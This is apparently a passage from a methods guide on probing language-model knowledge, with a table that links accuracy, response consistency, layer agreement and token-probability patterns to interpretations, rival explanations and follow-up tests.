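A tester with access to the weights can combine accuracy and response consistency with measurements of the tokens and layers. The table lists patterns that might appear on a single question. Layer agreement can be compared only within one model, and any probe needs the controls described earlier.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Rival explanation | Next test |
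|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, stable in the later layers, tokens and responses | The model has learned the fact | A stable guess from the type of question | Ask related questions, and ask the same question about a similar invented subject |
| Correct answer in the middle layers, unstable responses | Later layers or the wording interfere with a stored answer | The lens or probe favours that answer on every question | Check other questions and matched wrong answers, then replace the late components' outputs with their averages |
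| Wrong answer, stable at all levels | The model has learned a misconception or a strong association | The answer key is wrong, or the model favours an option's position | Check the key, shuffle the options and test recall with a training-like passage |
| Each wording gives a stable answer, but only some are correct, as in a large reliability gap | The model stores the fact, but recall depends on the wording | Some paraphrases change the meaning, or the successes are guesses | Check the paraphrases, then count successes on new ones |
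| Correct answer ranks second among the tokens, responses mostly wrong | The model nearly recalls the fact | The model knows only which answers are plausible | Compare the ranks of equally common wrong answers, then supply the first token |
| Low layer agreement, stable and correct responses | The answer forms late, perhaps from written reasoning | The lens cannot decode the earlier layers | Use a tuned lens and compare questions answered with and without reasoning |
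| Token probabilities divided, responses agree in meaning | The model has one answer and several ways to word it | The grouping treats different answers as the same | Read the groups and add up the probabilities of equivalent answers |
| Correct and stable alone, wrong after misleading context | The context overrides a stored answer | The original answer was a weakly held guess | Ask again in a fresh conversation, add neutral context and test related facts |
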